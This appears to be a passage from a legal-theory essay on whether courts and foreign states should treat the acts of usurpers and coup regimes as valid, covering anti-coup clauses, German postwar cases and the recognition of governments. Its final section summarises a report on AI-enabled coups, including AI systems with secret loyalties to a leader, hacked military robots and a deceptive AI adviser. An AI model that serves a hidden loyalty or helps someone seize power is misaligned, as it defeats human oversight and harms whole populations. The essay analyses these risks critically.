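The resignations did not save the condemned men in Rhodesia or shorten Smith's rule. Young became chief justice of Botswana within days, but he lost his Rhodesian pension, received none from Britain, and practised law until he was 85. Fieldsend moved to London, and in 1980 Robert Mugabe, the first prime minister of independent Zimbabwe, invited him back as its first chief justice, according to the obituary reprinted in Vukutu's *Vale John Fieldsend, CJ*. Two years later Fieldsend publicly condemned a trial held in a sports stadium in front of 2,000 spectators.

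## Laws and courts that deny validity to an effective regime

The judges who resisted usurpers in Rhodesia and Nigeria had to work out their own reasons, because the constitutions they were defending had no rule about what should happen after an overthrow. Many constitutions now provide that they stay in force whoever controls the country, and some make a coup a crime or forbid judges to approve it. After the Nazi and East German regimes ended, German courts accepted that both states had made law, but held that a few of their rules had never bound anyone, however faithfully officials had applied them.

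### Constitutions that outlaw their own overthrow

Mexico adopted such a clause in 1857, after a dictatorship. Under what is now Article 136, the constitution does not lose its "force and effect" even if a rebellion interrupts its observance. When the people recover their liberty, it applies again, and the courts are to try those who served in the rebel government or cooperated with it. Crouch and Sperfeldt (2025), in *Constitutional Coup-Proofing*, found anti-coup provisions in 64 current constitutions, 51 of them in countries with a history of military rule. The provisions vary in what they demand:

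- Uganda's Article 3 (1995) follows the Mexican clause closely. It also makes it treason to overthrow or amend the constitution by violent or other unlawful means.
- Ghana's Article 3 (1992) punishes the same conduct with death, and gives citizens the right and duty to "do all in their power" to restore the constitution. A court's punishment of someone for resisting a coup is void, and that person can ask the Supreme Court for compensation.
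- Mali's constitution of 1992 made any coup an "imprescriptible crime against the Malian people", meaning that the time limit for prosecuting it never runs out.
- Under Burkina Faso's Article 167 (1991), power that does not derive from the constitution, "notably resulting from a coup d'état, is illegal", and citizens may respond with civil disobedience.
- Pakistan's Article 6 makes it high treason to abrogate, subvert or suspend the constitution, or to hold it in abeyance, by force or other unconstitutional means. Since 2010 it has added that such an act "shall not be validated by any court".

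Pakistan's legislators have revised their clause to close gaps that usurpers had used. The assembly that wrote it in 1973 wanted "to eliminate any possibility" of a future abrogation, but its text covered only abrogating or subverting the constitution. Zia announced in 1977 that he was holding the constitution in abeyance, and the judges validated his coup. In 2010 Parliament extended the clause to cover suspending the constitution or holding it in abeyance, and barred courts from validating any of these acts.

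In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament created a Federal Constitutional Court, which ranks above the Supreme Court in constitutional cases. The News' *What have changes been made by NA to Senate-approved 27 Amendment* (2025) reports that the Senate's draft did not name the new court in the clause that bars courts from validating coups, and that the National Assembly added it. A lawyer interviewed by the newspaper called most of the Assembly's late changes cosmetic. This one probably was, since the clause already covered "any court", but it does prevent a compliant judge from arguing that the new court was exempt.

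The same act weakened Article 6 much more than the insertion strengthened it. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) gives lifelong protection from criminal proceedings to the president and to any field marshal, a rank the government had given the army chief, Asim Munir, earlier that year. JURIST's *How Pakistan’s 27th Constitutional Amendment Shields Its Army Chief From Accountability* (2025), a commentary published before the vote, urged parliament to state that the new immunity did not override Article 6, but the enacted text has no such exception. Pakistan's constitution therefore forbids every court to approve a coup while protecting the officer best placed to carry one out. If he abrogated the constitution and a later government restored it, he would regain his immunity. A court might refuse to let him rely on a constitution he had tried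 to destroy, but the clause bars all criminal proceedings, so the court would have to read that exception into it.

### Whether a clause can protect itself

A constitutional clause that denies validity to usurpers works only while officials follow the constitution that contains it. On Kelsen's theory, the clause lapses with all the other rules when the legal order stops being effective. Usurpers can also replace the constitution. *Coups and Constitutional Change* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) puts the chance of a new constitution after a successful coup at 42 per cent. Mexico's 1857 constitution was replaced despite promising its own permanence. The victors of the Mexican revolution wrote a new constitution in 1917 through a special convention, which the 1857 amendment rules did not allow, and copied the promise into it.

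Defenders of these clauses can answer that they are addressed to future prosecutors and to people who would otherwise have an excuse, such as judges in Uganda. In 1966 Uganda's judges would recognise a revolution only if the existing constitution had not contemplated it. The present constitution does contemplate a government installed by force, and specifies what should happen to its members. If the 1966 test is taken literally, no coup there could now meet it. A judge could reply that "contemplate" meant "authorise", but she would have to defend that reading in public against a text that contradicts her result.

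The clauses may also make it easier for an officer or a tax collector to refuse an order, since he can cite the constitution instead of his own politics. How much this helps depends on whether others resist too. In September 2015, the presidential guard in Burkina Faso arrested the interim leaders. Crowds protested, regular army units marched on the capital, and the coup collapsed in about a week. A military court later sentenced its leader, General Gilbert Diendéré, to twenty years in prison. Article 167 was still in the constitution in 2022, when the army accepted two coups. Courts can also ignore a clear text. Dabiré and Socher found that the constitutional courts of Mali and Burkina Faso installed coup leaders despite these provisions.

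Prosecutors may not need a constitutional clause against coups. In September 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro of plotting a coup. The constitution has a clause on armed action against the constitutional order, but the case rested on the criminal code. Crouch and Sperfeldt argue that a constitutional crime is harder for a new regime to repeal, but this holds only if the regime follows the amendment procedure, which a coup leader by definition has not done.

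Nobody seems to have measured whether these clauses deter coups. Crouch and Sperfeldt classify the texts but do not estimate their effects, and the national histories are mixed. Ghana already had a constitutional right to resist when Jerry Rawlings overthrew its government in 1981. It has had no coup since adopting the stronger version in 1992, and Uganda has had none since 1995. Argentina has had none since military rule ended in 1983, but it added its clause only in 1994, so the clause can't explain the first eleven years without a coup.

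A statistical comparison of countries with and without such provisions would be hard to interpret. Drafters tend to adopt them after a coup or other break, so the countries that have them were already more prone to coups. Ghana and Argentina also reformed their armies in the same period, which would make their provisions look more effective than they were. The wider evidence that constitutional rules restrain would-be autocrats is thin.

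Rulers who came to power by force have also adopted or kept these provisions. Blaise Compaoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in 1987, oversaw the drafting of Article 167, and Mali's junta kept the ban on coups in its 2023 constitution. Ghana's 1992 constitution combined the death penalty for future usurpers with a ban on lawsuits over the actions of Rawlings's government. Such provisions protect whoever is in power from rivals while exempting the last successful coup.

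### The trial of Pervez Musharraf

Pakistan has used its treason clause against a ruler who had governed, Pervez Musharraf. A first attempt to have him prosecuted failed in 2005, while he was president. Only the federal government can bring a treason charge, so the case did not begin until 2013, when Nawaz Sharif, the prime minister Musharraf had overthrown in 1999, returned to office.

The charge concerned the six-week state of emergency that began in November 2007, not the 1999 coup. The Supreme Court had validated the coup in 2000, and Dawn reported that in 2023 Justice Athar Minallah complained in court that this ruling was still "good law". The emergency, by contrast, had lost its judicial approval in 2009, which made it much easier to prosecute.

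Musharraf left the country in 2016, and on 17 December 2019 a special court convicted him in his absence by two votes to one and sentenced him to death. Dawn's *Musharraf 'persistently, stubbornly' delayed, evaded high treason trial, says detailed verdict* (2019) sets out the disagreement. The majority held that he had subverted the constitution by taking over the functions of other branches of the state, and by forcing judges out of office or making them swear a new oath. Justice Nazar Akbar dissented because he read Article 6, as it stood in 2007, as covering only abrogation and subversion. He said Musharraf had suspended the constitution, which parliament did not make treason until April 2010. The News' *Justice Nazar Akbar’s dissenting judgment* reports that Akbar also thought the National Assembly had endorsed the emergency by a resolution four days after it began.

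Pakistan's constitution expressly allows retroactive laws against abrogating or subverting a constitution but does not mention suspending one, so Akbar was right that the 2010 wording could not support the conviction. But the majority had a good answer, because a ruler who removes the chief justice while the Supreme Court is deciding whether he can lawfully be president has subverted the constitution in the ordinary sense of the word. The assembly's resolution is a weaker defence, because an ordinary vote cannot authorise what the constitution treats as a crime.

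The army said the verdict had caused "pain and anguish" in its ranks, and the government called the trial unfair. One judge had also ordered officials to drag Musharraf's corpse to a square in Islamabad and hang it there for three days if he died before his execution. The other judge who found Musharraf guilty refused to sign that part. In January 2020 the Lahore High Court ruled the special court unconstitutional, which cancelled the sentence.

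Musharraf died in February 2023. In January 2024 the Supreme Court set aside the Lahore ruling. His heirs had not come forward to pursue his appeal against his conviction, so the judges held that the appeal had lapsed and that the conviction "subsists", as Dawn reported. No higher court decided whether the emergency was treason.

The clause did provide a charge, and a military ruler's conviction now stands in Pakistan. But he served none of his sentence, and the case began only after he had lost power and a man he had once deposed had become prime minister. At a hearing in the appeals, Justice Minallah remarked that nobody had opposed strong rulers until they weakened, citing the Asma Jilani judgment as an example, according to The Express Tribune's *SC urges accountability of martial law-endorsing judges*. JURIST describes the army chief's office as vulnerable after the trial. Perhaps the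 best evidence that the conviction worried anyone is that parliament made the holder of that office immune within two years of the final ruling.

### Radbruch's formula

The German approach began with Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and former justice minister whom the Nazis had dismissed from his university post. In a 1946 article on "statutory lawlessness", he asked what courts should do with the laws of the fallen regime. He valued legal certainty, and his starting point was that a law backed by legislation and power takes priority even when it is unjust. He made two exceptions:

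- A statute must give way if its conflict with justice reaches an intolerable degree.
- A statute is not law at all if its makers did not even aim at justice, and deliberately denied the equality at the core of it.

Radbruch admitted that nobody could draw a sharp line for the first exception. The second is clearer in principle, but a judge must establish what the lawmakers intended.

His formula tests one rule at a time and assumes the rest of the legal order is valid, regardless of how the lawmakers came to power. The laws of a general who seized power illegally but governed mildly would pass, while a law passed by an elected parliament could fail. The formula would give little help to the detainee in a typical case after a coup, because a decree allowing detention without trial, though harsh, resembles laws that many lawful governments have passed.

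### Citizenship taken in 1941

A Nazi decree of November 1941 stripped Jews living abroad of German citizenship and confiscated their property. One of them, a lawyer, had emigrated to Amsterdam shortly before the war, and the Germans deported him in 1942. After the war, German courts had to decide who would inherit from him, and German inheritance law governed the estate only if he had died a German citizen. The lower courts held that the decree had made him stateless.

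In February 1968 the Federal Constitutional Court disagreed, holding that the decree contradicted justice so intolerably that it was void from the beginning. Officials had carried out the decree for years, but the court reasoned that a wrong that plainly violates the basic principles of law does not become law because officials apply it and people obey it.

This rejects the doctrine of efficacy about as directly as a court could, but only for the decree. Eleven years earlier the same court had accepted that Hitler's government could make valid law because its rule had taken hold in practice, and it did not withdraw that view. Effective rule therefore gave the regime the power to make law, but did not guarantee that every rule it made was valid.

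The judges also limited the effects of the decree's invalidity, because they did not want to force German citizenship on survivors who had good reason to reject it. Under the postwar constitution, survivors who had lost their citizenship in this way got it back if they settled in Germany again or applied for it. Those who had died before the end of the war counted as Germans unless there was evidence that they had wanted to give up their citizenship.

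### The shootings at the Berlin Wall

On 1 December 1984 two East German border guards shot Michael Schmidt, aged twenty, as he climbed the Berlin Wall on a ladder. He did not reach a hospital for about two hours and died there, though prompt treatment would have saved him. East Germany's border law allowed guards to shoot to prevent a serious crime, and officials treated most escapes over the Wall as serious crimes. Guards who stopped an escape could expect praise and a bonus. After reunification, a Berlin court convicted both guards in 1992 and gave them suspended sentences.

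Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions that November. It had to get round the German constitution's ban on punishing anyone for an act that was not a crime when he did it, and it gave two reasons:

- A rule that let guards kill unarmed people merely for trying to leave was so unjust that it could not excuse the killing. The judges cited Radbruch, but conceded that the shootings were not comparable to Nazi mass murder, and so looked for firmer support in the human rights treaty that East Germany had ratified, which protects life and the freedom to leave one's country.
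- The guards had broken East German law anyway. Read in the light of the treaty and of its own requirement to spare life where possible, the border law did not allow the shots.

The second argument avoids retroactive punishment, but it relies on a reading of the law that no East German judge would have adopted. One who tried would probably have lost his post. The judges in these trials presented what East German law should have meant as what it had meant. The Federal Constitutional Court was more open about this in 1996, in a case involving members of the council that had controlled the border. It held that the strict ban on retroactive punishment rests on people's trust in laws made by democratic legislatures that respect human rights, and that a state that used its law to encourage killing could not create that trust.

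Three of East Germany's leaders, including its last communist head of state, Egon Krenz, challenged their convictions in the European Court of Human Rights, as did a former border guard who had shot a swimmer in 1972, when he was twenty. On 22 March 2001 the court ruled unanimously against the leaders and 14 to 3 against the guard. It relied on East Germany's own constitution and statutes, which protected life, and held that the secret practice of shooting people at the border had made those protections ineffective and did not count as law.

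The split makes sense because Krenz and his colleagues had helped create the gap between the published law and the practice, so they could hardly plead that they had relied on the practice. A conscript, by contrast, had learned the law from his officers. The best argument against the conscript is that the authorities hid the killings from the public and lied to victims' families, which suggests that people inside the system knew the killings were indefensible. German courts took the difference into account by giving most guards suspended sentences, while Krenz received six and a half years.

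### Hart and Fuller on punishing the past

In 1958 Hart and the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller disagreed about retroactive punishment in the case of a woman who had wanted to be rid of her husband, a soldier. In 1944 she reported insulting remarks he had made about Hitler while home on leave. A military court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 a West German court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty.

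Hart understood the court to have held that the Nazi statute she relied on was too immoral to be law. He thought this hid a hard choice. In his view the statute was law, though too evil to obey, and the honest options were to let her go or to pass a retroactive statute and admit that punishing her sacrificed an important principle to avoid a worse result. Critics later pointed out that the court had treated the Nazi statute as valid and had convicted her because nothing obliged her to use it. Hart's argument doesn't depend on his reading of this case, since other German courts did reason as he described.

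Fuller denied that the statute was clearly law. Nazi rulers made secret laws, legalised murders after the event, and let judges ignore the text when it was inconvenient. The statute used against the husband punished public remarks, and he had spoken at home. Fuller argued that a system that disregards its own published rules to this extent loses the features that make it a legal system. But he also preferred a retroactive statute, because it would mark a clean break with the past.

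Fuller's argument fits the border cases better than Radbruch's formula. The European judges relied on the kind of gap Fuller described, between published rules and secret practice. His argument would not help against a regime that published cruel rules and followed them exactly, as the Nazi government largely did with the citizenship decree. A court would then need either Radbruch's formula or a new statute. Hart's demand for candour still applies to the Federal Court of Justice's reading of the border law, and the 1996 ruling comes closer to meeting it.

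### The law that stayed

These refusals affected very little of the Nazi or East German legal system. The Allies repealed the most openly political Nazi laws in 1945, and the West German constitution kept the remaining older law in force where it did not conflict with the constitution. Germany's definition of murder still uses wording from a Nazi statute of 1941. The treaty that reunified Germany in 1990 left East German court judgments standing in general, but allowed challenges to those that violated the rule of law. East German marriages also remained valid.

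The United States Supreme Court had classified a fallen regime's acts differently in *Texas v. White* (1869). Texas owned federal bonds, and state law required the governor to endorse them before sale. During the Civil War the rebel legislature dropped that requirement, and in 1865 a military board traded some of the bonds to George White and John Chiles for medicine and cloth-making equipment. After the war, the state's new government sued to recover them.

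Chief Justice Salmon Chase held that secession had been void and that Texas had never left the Union, although a rebel government had controlled it for four years. He held that the rebel government's acts were generally valid if they were necessary for peace and good order, such as laws on marriage, inheritance and the transfer of property, but void if they supported the rebellion. The sale of the bonds had financed the war, so Texas could recover them. Justice Robert Grier dissented, arguing that whether Texas was a state was a question of political fact, and that in 1869 the army was governing it as a conquered province.

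Chase's test is close to the condonation that Pakistan's judges adopted in Asma Jilani, and it would invalidate some measures that Radbruch's formula would uphold. A mild decree raising money for a junta's soldiers, for example, supports the usurpation but is not intolerably unjust. Radbruch's formula would also invalidate some measures that Chase's test would uphold, because a court that asks only whether an act was part of ordinary life will enforce whatever the society treated as ordinary. Selling a human being was an ordinary transfer of property in the South, and in *Osborn v. Nicholson* (1872) the Supreme Court enforced payment for a slave sold in Arkansas a few weeks before that state seceded.

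## Recognition of governments by other states

Foreign governments cannot wait for a country's judges to settle who lawfully governs it. Within days of a coup they have to decide whose ambassador to receive and whose signature to accept. Recognition is a formal statement by one government that it accepts a person or group as the government of another country, and it has several practical effects:

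- The recognised government appoints the country's ambassadors and controls its embassies.
- It can usually draw on money and gold that the state keeps abroad. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves.
- It can sign treaties, borrow in the country's name and sue for the country in foreign courts.
- Its delegates normally take the country's seat at the United Nations. If rivals claim the seat, the General Assembly decides on the advice of a nine-member Credentials Committee, which often postpones the question and leaves the old delegates in place.

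Recognising a state is different from recognising its government. It means accepting that a territory is a country, which a coup rarely puts in doubt. Somalia, for example, remained a state through the 1990s without a working central government. Because the state continues, its debts and treaties survive a change of rulers, and the dispute is only over who may act for it.

### Effective control

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, overthrew the president. He won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259, replaced the constitution of 1871, and governed until August 1919, when he resigned and left for Europe. In August 1920 the restored government passed a law cancelling his contracts and some of his banknotes. Britain objected on behalf of the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in the cancelled notes, and of a British-owned company with an oil concession.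 Britain and Costa Rica asked William Howard Taft, Chief Justice of the United States, to arbitrate. The United Nations publishes his award as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923).

Costa Rica made three main arguments against being bound by Tinoco's acts, and Taft rejected them all:

- Leading powers had refused to recognise Tinoco, so he had never been the government. Taft replied that recognition is only evidence of control. Twenty states had recognised Tinoco. The United States had refused because he took power illegally, and its allies had probably followed its lead, so their refusals revealed little about who ran the country.
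- Tinoco's government violated the 1871 constitution. Taft thought it "a contradiction in terms" to expect a revolution to obey the constitution it overthrows.
- Britain had itself refused to recognise Tinoco and could not now claim that he had governed. Taft answered that Britain could change its mind, because Costa Rica had not relied on the refusal to its own harm.

Taft's test was whether the people within a government's reach recognised its control and no rival claimed to govern. Tinoco's government met it because the courts had sat, the congress had legislated, and nobody had seriously resisted him for two years. Britain's claims still failed, because the bank had known that the money was for Tinoco's personal use in exile and the oil concession violated Tinoco's own constitution.

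The best argument for Taft's approach is that foreigners need someone who can make binding commitments for the country. Otherwise every lender would have to judge whether the government was constitutional, and each new government could disown the last one's debts. The drawback is that whoever captures the capital can borrow money that the population must repay. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that this power to borrow is a motive for coups.

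Genaro Estrada, Mexico's foreign secretary, announced in 1930 that Mexico would stop granting recognition to governments and would only keep or withdraw its diplomats. He thought it insulting for one country to judge another's government. Mexicans had reason to dislike the practice, since Washington had withheld recognition from their government in the early 1920s while pressing it over American property. Estrada's reasoning applies to foreign governments and leaves a country's own citizens and courts free to judge, so Mahmud goes too far in taking the Estrada doctrine to imply that success is the only measure of a usurper's validity.

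Britain moved in the same direction fifty years later. In 1951 the foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, had told Parliament that Britain should recognise a regime that met the conditions of control, whether or not Britain approved of it. The public still took recognition as approval. In 1980 Lord Carrington announced that Britain would no longer recognise governments, and would base its dealings with a new regime on whether the regime controlled the territory and seemed likely to keep control.

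### Democratic legitimacy

In 1907 Carlos Tobar, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, proposed the opposite policy, that the American republics should deny recognition to governments that came to power by revolution against the constitution. That December the five Central American republics agreed not to recognise a government produced by a coup until free elections had restored constitutional rule. Costa Rica relied on this treaty against Britain, but Taft pointed out that Britain had not signed it. He added that every signatory except Nicaragua had accepted that Tinoco's election met the requirement. That election, with only 259 opposing votes, shows how easily a usurper could satisfy the rule.

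The policy had more effect in two later cases, where other states could recognise an elected leader instead. In September 1991 Haiti's army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide, who had won about two-thirds of the vote nine months earlier. Foreign governments continued to treat him as president in exile, and the UN General Assembly refused to accept the regime that replaced him. The generals held power for three years despite an embargo, until the Security Council had authorised force and American troops were on their way. Aristide returned in October 1994.

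Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia since his 1994 coup. According to Odinkalu, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights later condemned that coup as a grave violation of Gambians' right to choose their government. Jammeh lost the December 2016 election to Adama Barrow, conceded, and then changed his mind. The African Union announced that it would stop recognising him when his term ended on 19 January 2017. Barrow took the oath that day in the Gambian embassy in Senegal, West African troops crossed into The Gambia, and Jammeh left the country two days later.

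Non-recognition deprived both usurpers of money and allies, but removing them took military force. Non-recognition also works poorly when the overthrown president had rigged his own election, because foreign governments then have no legitimate rival to support.

### The African Union's record

The African Union has more detailed rules than Tobar proposed. Article 30 of its founding treaty bars governments that took power unconstitutionally from its activities. A declaration of 2000 listed four kinds of unconstitutional change:

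- a military coup against an elected government;
- the replacement of an elected government by mercenaries;
- its replacement by rebels;
- an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free election.

The drafters also considered listing election rigging and the manipulation of constitutions, but the heads of state left these out. The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance later added the clause on amendments under which a regional court condemned Togo's new constitution. The Charter also bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that restore civilian rule. The Union enforces its rules mainly by suspending countries. Suspension is weaker than non-recognition because members can keep their embassies open and go on dealing with the new rulers.

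Soldiers took power eleven times in nine African countries between August 2020 and November 2025, twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso and once each in Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. The African Union suspended all of these countries except Chad, where generals installed the dead president's son in April 2021 and ignored the constitution's rules on succession. Chad's new rulers said they were responding to an attack by foreign mercenaries. Odinkalu points out that the Union gave Burkina Faso no such exemption in January 2022, although foreign jihadists had been attacking it for years.

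The Union has done much worse at keeping coup leaders off the ballot. By the end of 2025, three of the nine countries, Chad, Gabon and Guinea, had held presidential elections, and in each the leader installed by the soldiers ran and won. The Union lifted Gabon's suspension within weeks of General Oligui Nguema's victory. Given this record, a coup leader would expect the Union to suspend his country, then readmit it once he has won an election.

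Incumbents who change the rules have had even less to fear. By one count that Odinkalu cites, leaders in 18 African states lifted or altered term limits 24 times between 2002 and 2020. He argues that the Union has protected presidents from overthrow while neglecting its own rules on elections and term limits, so that a norm against authoritarian rule now protects rulers. The criticism seems fair, and it helps explain why crowds sometimes cheer the soldiers, since voters who cannot remove a president at the polls have no lawful way to do it.

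### Venezuela's gold

Britain's two grounds for recognising a government, control of the country and constitutional title, conflicted in a case about gold. In January 2019 Venezuela's National Assembly declared that President Nicolás Maduro had usurped his office after a flawed election, and that its own president, Juan Guaidó, was interim president under the constitution. On 4 February Britain recognised Guaidó "until credible presidential elections can be held", although Maduro still ran the country from day to day. A minister called this recognition a "case specific exception" to the 1980 policy.

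Each man appointed a board for the central bank, and the two boards sent conflicting instructions about gold worth some $1.95 billion at the Bank of England and about $120 million owed under a contract with Deutsche Bank. The courts below disagreed about what Britain had done:

- The trial judge held that Britain had recognised Guaidó, and that he could not question Guaidó's appointments.
- The Court of Appeal thought Britain might regard Guaidó as entitled to be president while also accepting that Maduro exercised the powers. Britain had kept its ambassador in Caracas and had refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's envoy. The judges wanted to ask the Foreign Office what it meant.

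Under the "one voice" principle, courts accept ministers' statements about which foreign rulers Britain recognises. The UK Supreme Court relied on this principle in *Maduro Board of the Central Bank of Venezuela v Guaidó Board* (2021), holding unanimously that the government's statement was clear and that judges could not use the government's conduct to qualify it.

No English court decided who controlled Venezuela. Guaidó's board conceded that Maduro had at least a degree of effective control but argued that this was irrelevant. The justices in effect agreed, but they left the choice between constitutional title and control to ministers, who had chosen title. They added that where ministers have said nothing, judges must find out for themselves who carries out the functions of government, a test much closer to Taft's.

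Linklaters' *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board* explains that the UK Supreme Court sent back the remaining question of whether English judges should recognise rulings by Venezuela's highest court that declared Guaidó's appointments void. In 2023 the English courts refused to recognise the rulings, so the appointments were effective in England despite being void in Venezuela. Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023) reports that English courts will not recognise a foreign judgment if doing so would conflict with the government's stated view.

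### Recent practice

Neither control of territory nor elections explains which governments other states recognised in 2025 and 2026. The Taliban had ruled nearly all of Afghanistan for almost four years when Russia became the first state to recognise their government, in July 2025. Other states withheld recognition, many of them citing the treatment of women, and a diplomat from the fallen republic still represented Afghanistan at the UN at the end of 2025.

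In Syria, Ahmed al-Sharaa's forces overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and a meeting of armed factions made him interim president the next month. He was unelected, and Kurdish-led forces still held the north-east. Yet Britain restored diplomatic relations in July 2025, he addressed the General Assembly that September, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions on him in November. Al-Sharaa had more to offer the governments deciding on recognition than the Taliban did, although the Taliban had the stronger claim to control.

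Madagascar's highest constitutional court supported the colonel from the day he took power, but the African Union suspended the country the next day.

American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026 and took him to the United States to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, replaced him. Two days later the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told MPs that Britain continued "not to recognise the vice-president's regime as legitimate", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 5th January 2026* (2026). Washington had refused for years to recognise Maduro, but in March it agreed to restore relations with Rodríguez, although no election had been held since his removal. It then told a federal court in New York that she was the "sole" head of state able to act for Venezuela in the cases there (MercoPress, 2026).

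The gold was still in London in October, when Rodríguez demanded its return, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026). *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves* (De La Cruz, 2026) reported that she had told the foreign ministry and the attorney general to start the necessary procedures. Martinez's *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (2026) estimated that rising prices had brought the gold's value to roughly $4 billion. Guaidó no longer has a rival claim, because the opposition's assembly ended his interim government in January 2023. If Rodríguez sues, the 2021 judgment suggests that the judges will first look for a clear statement from ministers. Without one, they would have to ask who actually governs Venezuela, which would favour her.

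### Why a judge at home should not borrow the test

Munir and Uganda's judges both relied partly on international law when they upheld usurpers. In Rhodesia, Beadle's definitions of de facto and de jure government match Morrison's 1951 statement almost word for word. Beadle saw no reason why a national court should not use them, since a government that met the tests of international law should meet those of a national court all the more easily.

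But Morrison was explaining when Britain would deal with a foreign regime. As a British diplomat, he had no need to decide whether Rhodesia's ministers could lawfully imprison someone. Taft did write in his award that a revolution sets aside the old fundamental law as far as the change of rulers requires, which would help a usurper at home. He needed this point only to decide whether Costa Rica had to answer to foreigners for Tinoco's contracts. A committee of the restored government had already called for Tinoco's indictment for military revolution, and nothing in the award prevented Costa Rica from trying him.

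The gold case shows another danger in borrowing from international law, because recognition depends on the policy of the state that grants it. A Venezuelan judge who relied on foreign recognition in 2019 would have had to apply Guaidó's decrees if she followed Britain and Maduro's if she followed Russia. Mahmud adds that judges who borrowed from international law took only the rule that suited the usurper. If international law binds a national court on this question, the court should also apply the right of peoples to self-determination and the human rights treaties, which count against a ruler who governs by force.

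Foreign recognition can still be useful evidence that a new regime is in control, as Taft allowed. Embassies watch the regime closely, and their governments' willingness to sign agreements with it suggests that it can carry them out. But this evidence helps only a judge who has already decided, based on her own country's law, that control is what matters. It has also become scarcer since governments such as Britain's stopped routinely announcing recognition.

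Mexico treats the recognition of foreign governments separately from the legality of its own. The Estrada doctrine allows its diplomats to deal with a general who has seized power in a neighbouring country, but Article 136 of its constitution would require its judges to treat a general who seized power in Mexico as a rebel.

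## An order enforced by AI systems

Every usurper in the cases so far needed soldiers to close parliament, police to make arrests and clerks to collect taxes. These people could refuse, and in Burkina Faso in 2015 the regular army turned against the coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, warns that a small group, or even one person, could seize a state by using AI systems in place of people who might refuse.

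Nobody has seized power this way. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI systems were still too limited to help much with a coup. They have improved greatly since then, but no government has yet handed most of the work of its soldiers and officials to AI.

AI enforcement matters to the law of coups because lasting control has usually implied some cooperation, and Peftinas defended the efficacy doctrine on that basis. If he is correct, a regime that survives for years must have persuaded, paid or frightened many people into working for it, and some of them could have stopped. We learn much less about a population from a regime that survives because machines enforce its orders.

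### How machines could replace the people who refuse

Forethought describes three routes:

- A leader openly deploys AI systems that obey him. In one scenario, officials replace soldiers with AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict.
- Someone builds in a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company has its systems train their successors to serve him while appearing trustworthy, and the army later adopts systems with the same hidden loyalty.
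- A few people have sole access to the most capable systems. A president uses them to hack into the army's robots, disables some and imposes martial law with the rest.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises the related worry that power could build up unnoticed by outsiders in companies that keep their strongest systems for internal use.

Forethought also imagines a coup carried out partly by people, in which officers hack an AI adviser that most of the army uses and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed because people expect them to and so don't resist. Once in power, the new rulers could use AI workers to defeat strikes and eventually to replace even the people who had helped them.

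The most extreme version is open to doubt. Forethought itself expects strong pressure for military systems to follow the law, and it acknowledged that robots able to match people at every physical task would require significant technical progress. A leader who relied on machines would also have to trust them to stay obedient. It seems more likely that a few dozen people would take over and machines would do most of the enforcement.

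Suppose a president expects to lose an election. AI-controlled robots guard the capital, and AI agents run the tax office, the police databases and the prisons. He and about forty helpers set all of these systems to take orders only from his office. The robots close parliament and confine its members to their homes. He cancels the election, abrogates the constitution and issues a new one. Its preamble endorses government by the people, but its provisions make him president for life and allow only him to amend it. The courts stay open, with human judges.

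Six months later, a teacher starts to organise a strike. A police system reads her messages, and robots detain her within the hour under a new decree. Her lawyer applies for habeas corpus. By now almost everyone pays their taxes to the new government, and nobody has died.

### Kelsen: rules that people cannot break

Under Kelsen's principle of efficacy, compliance counts whatever its motive. The theory also does not seem to require that a human make the arrest. When a speed camera triggers a fine, lawyers treat the fine as an act of the state, and they could treat the robots' arrest the same way. The new order has no working rival, so the teacher stays in prison unless six months is too short to show lasting effectiveness.

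Machine enforcement could run into Kelsen's upper limit on efficacy, since he thought that a rule nobody could break would be pointless. It can work in two ways, and only one of them reaches this limit:

- The system detects nearly every breach and punishes it. People can still break the rule, so it remains a rule, however harsh.
- The system makes the breach impossible. The teacher's phone will not send a message about a strike, or the bank's software will not pay into a strike fund. Such a ban works like a locked door.

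The argument could also extend to officials, since Kelsen saw law mainly as rules for them. If the officials are machines that cannot depart from their instructions, nobody can break those rules either, and "officials ought to detain strikers" only describes what the machines do. An order built entirely in this way would be hard to call law.

The argument is a good one, but it would not free the teacher. Real systems malfunction and sometimes disregard instructions, so breaches remain possible, and she is in prison because she broke the rule. People the system stopped in advance may have a stronger theoretical complaint, but they have no detention to challenge.

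Enforcement by AI systems is a practical problem for every test in these cases. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns that "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents discover and penalise even the most minor breach, would suppress civil disobedience. It could also obstruct legal challenges, because the authorities could punish challengers before a court heard them. Fewer people who had resisted a decree would then get to court, and judges would see little resistance. Courts in Seychelles and Fiji have counted that in a regime's favour.

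### Hart: who the officials are

Hart held that a legal system exists only if the public generally obeys its rules and its officials accept its rule of recognition. Public obedience is easy to show here, but it is hard to say who the officials are when machines make the arrests, run the prisons and assess the taxes.

The officials in Hart's account might be the president and his forty helpers. Hart set no minimum number, and forty people can share a standard if they would object when one of them issued a decree without authority. But Forethought is concerned that the group could shrink to one man. A ruler who can change the rule whenever he likes, with nobody in a position to object, is hardly holding himself to a common standard.

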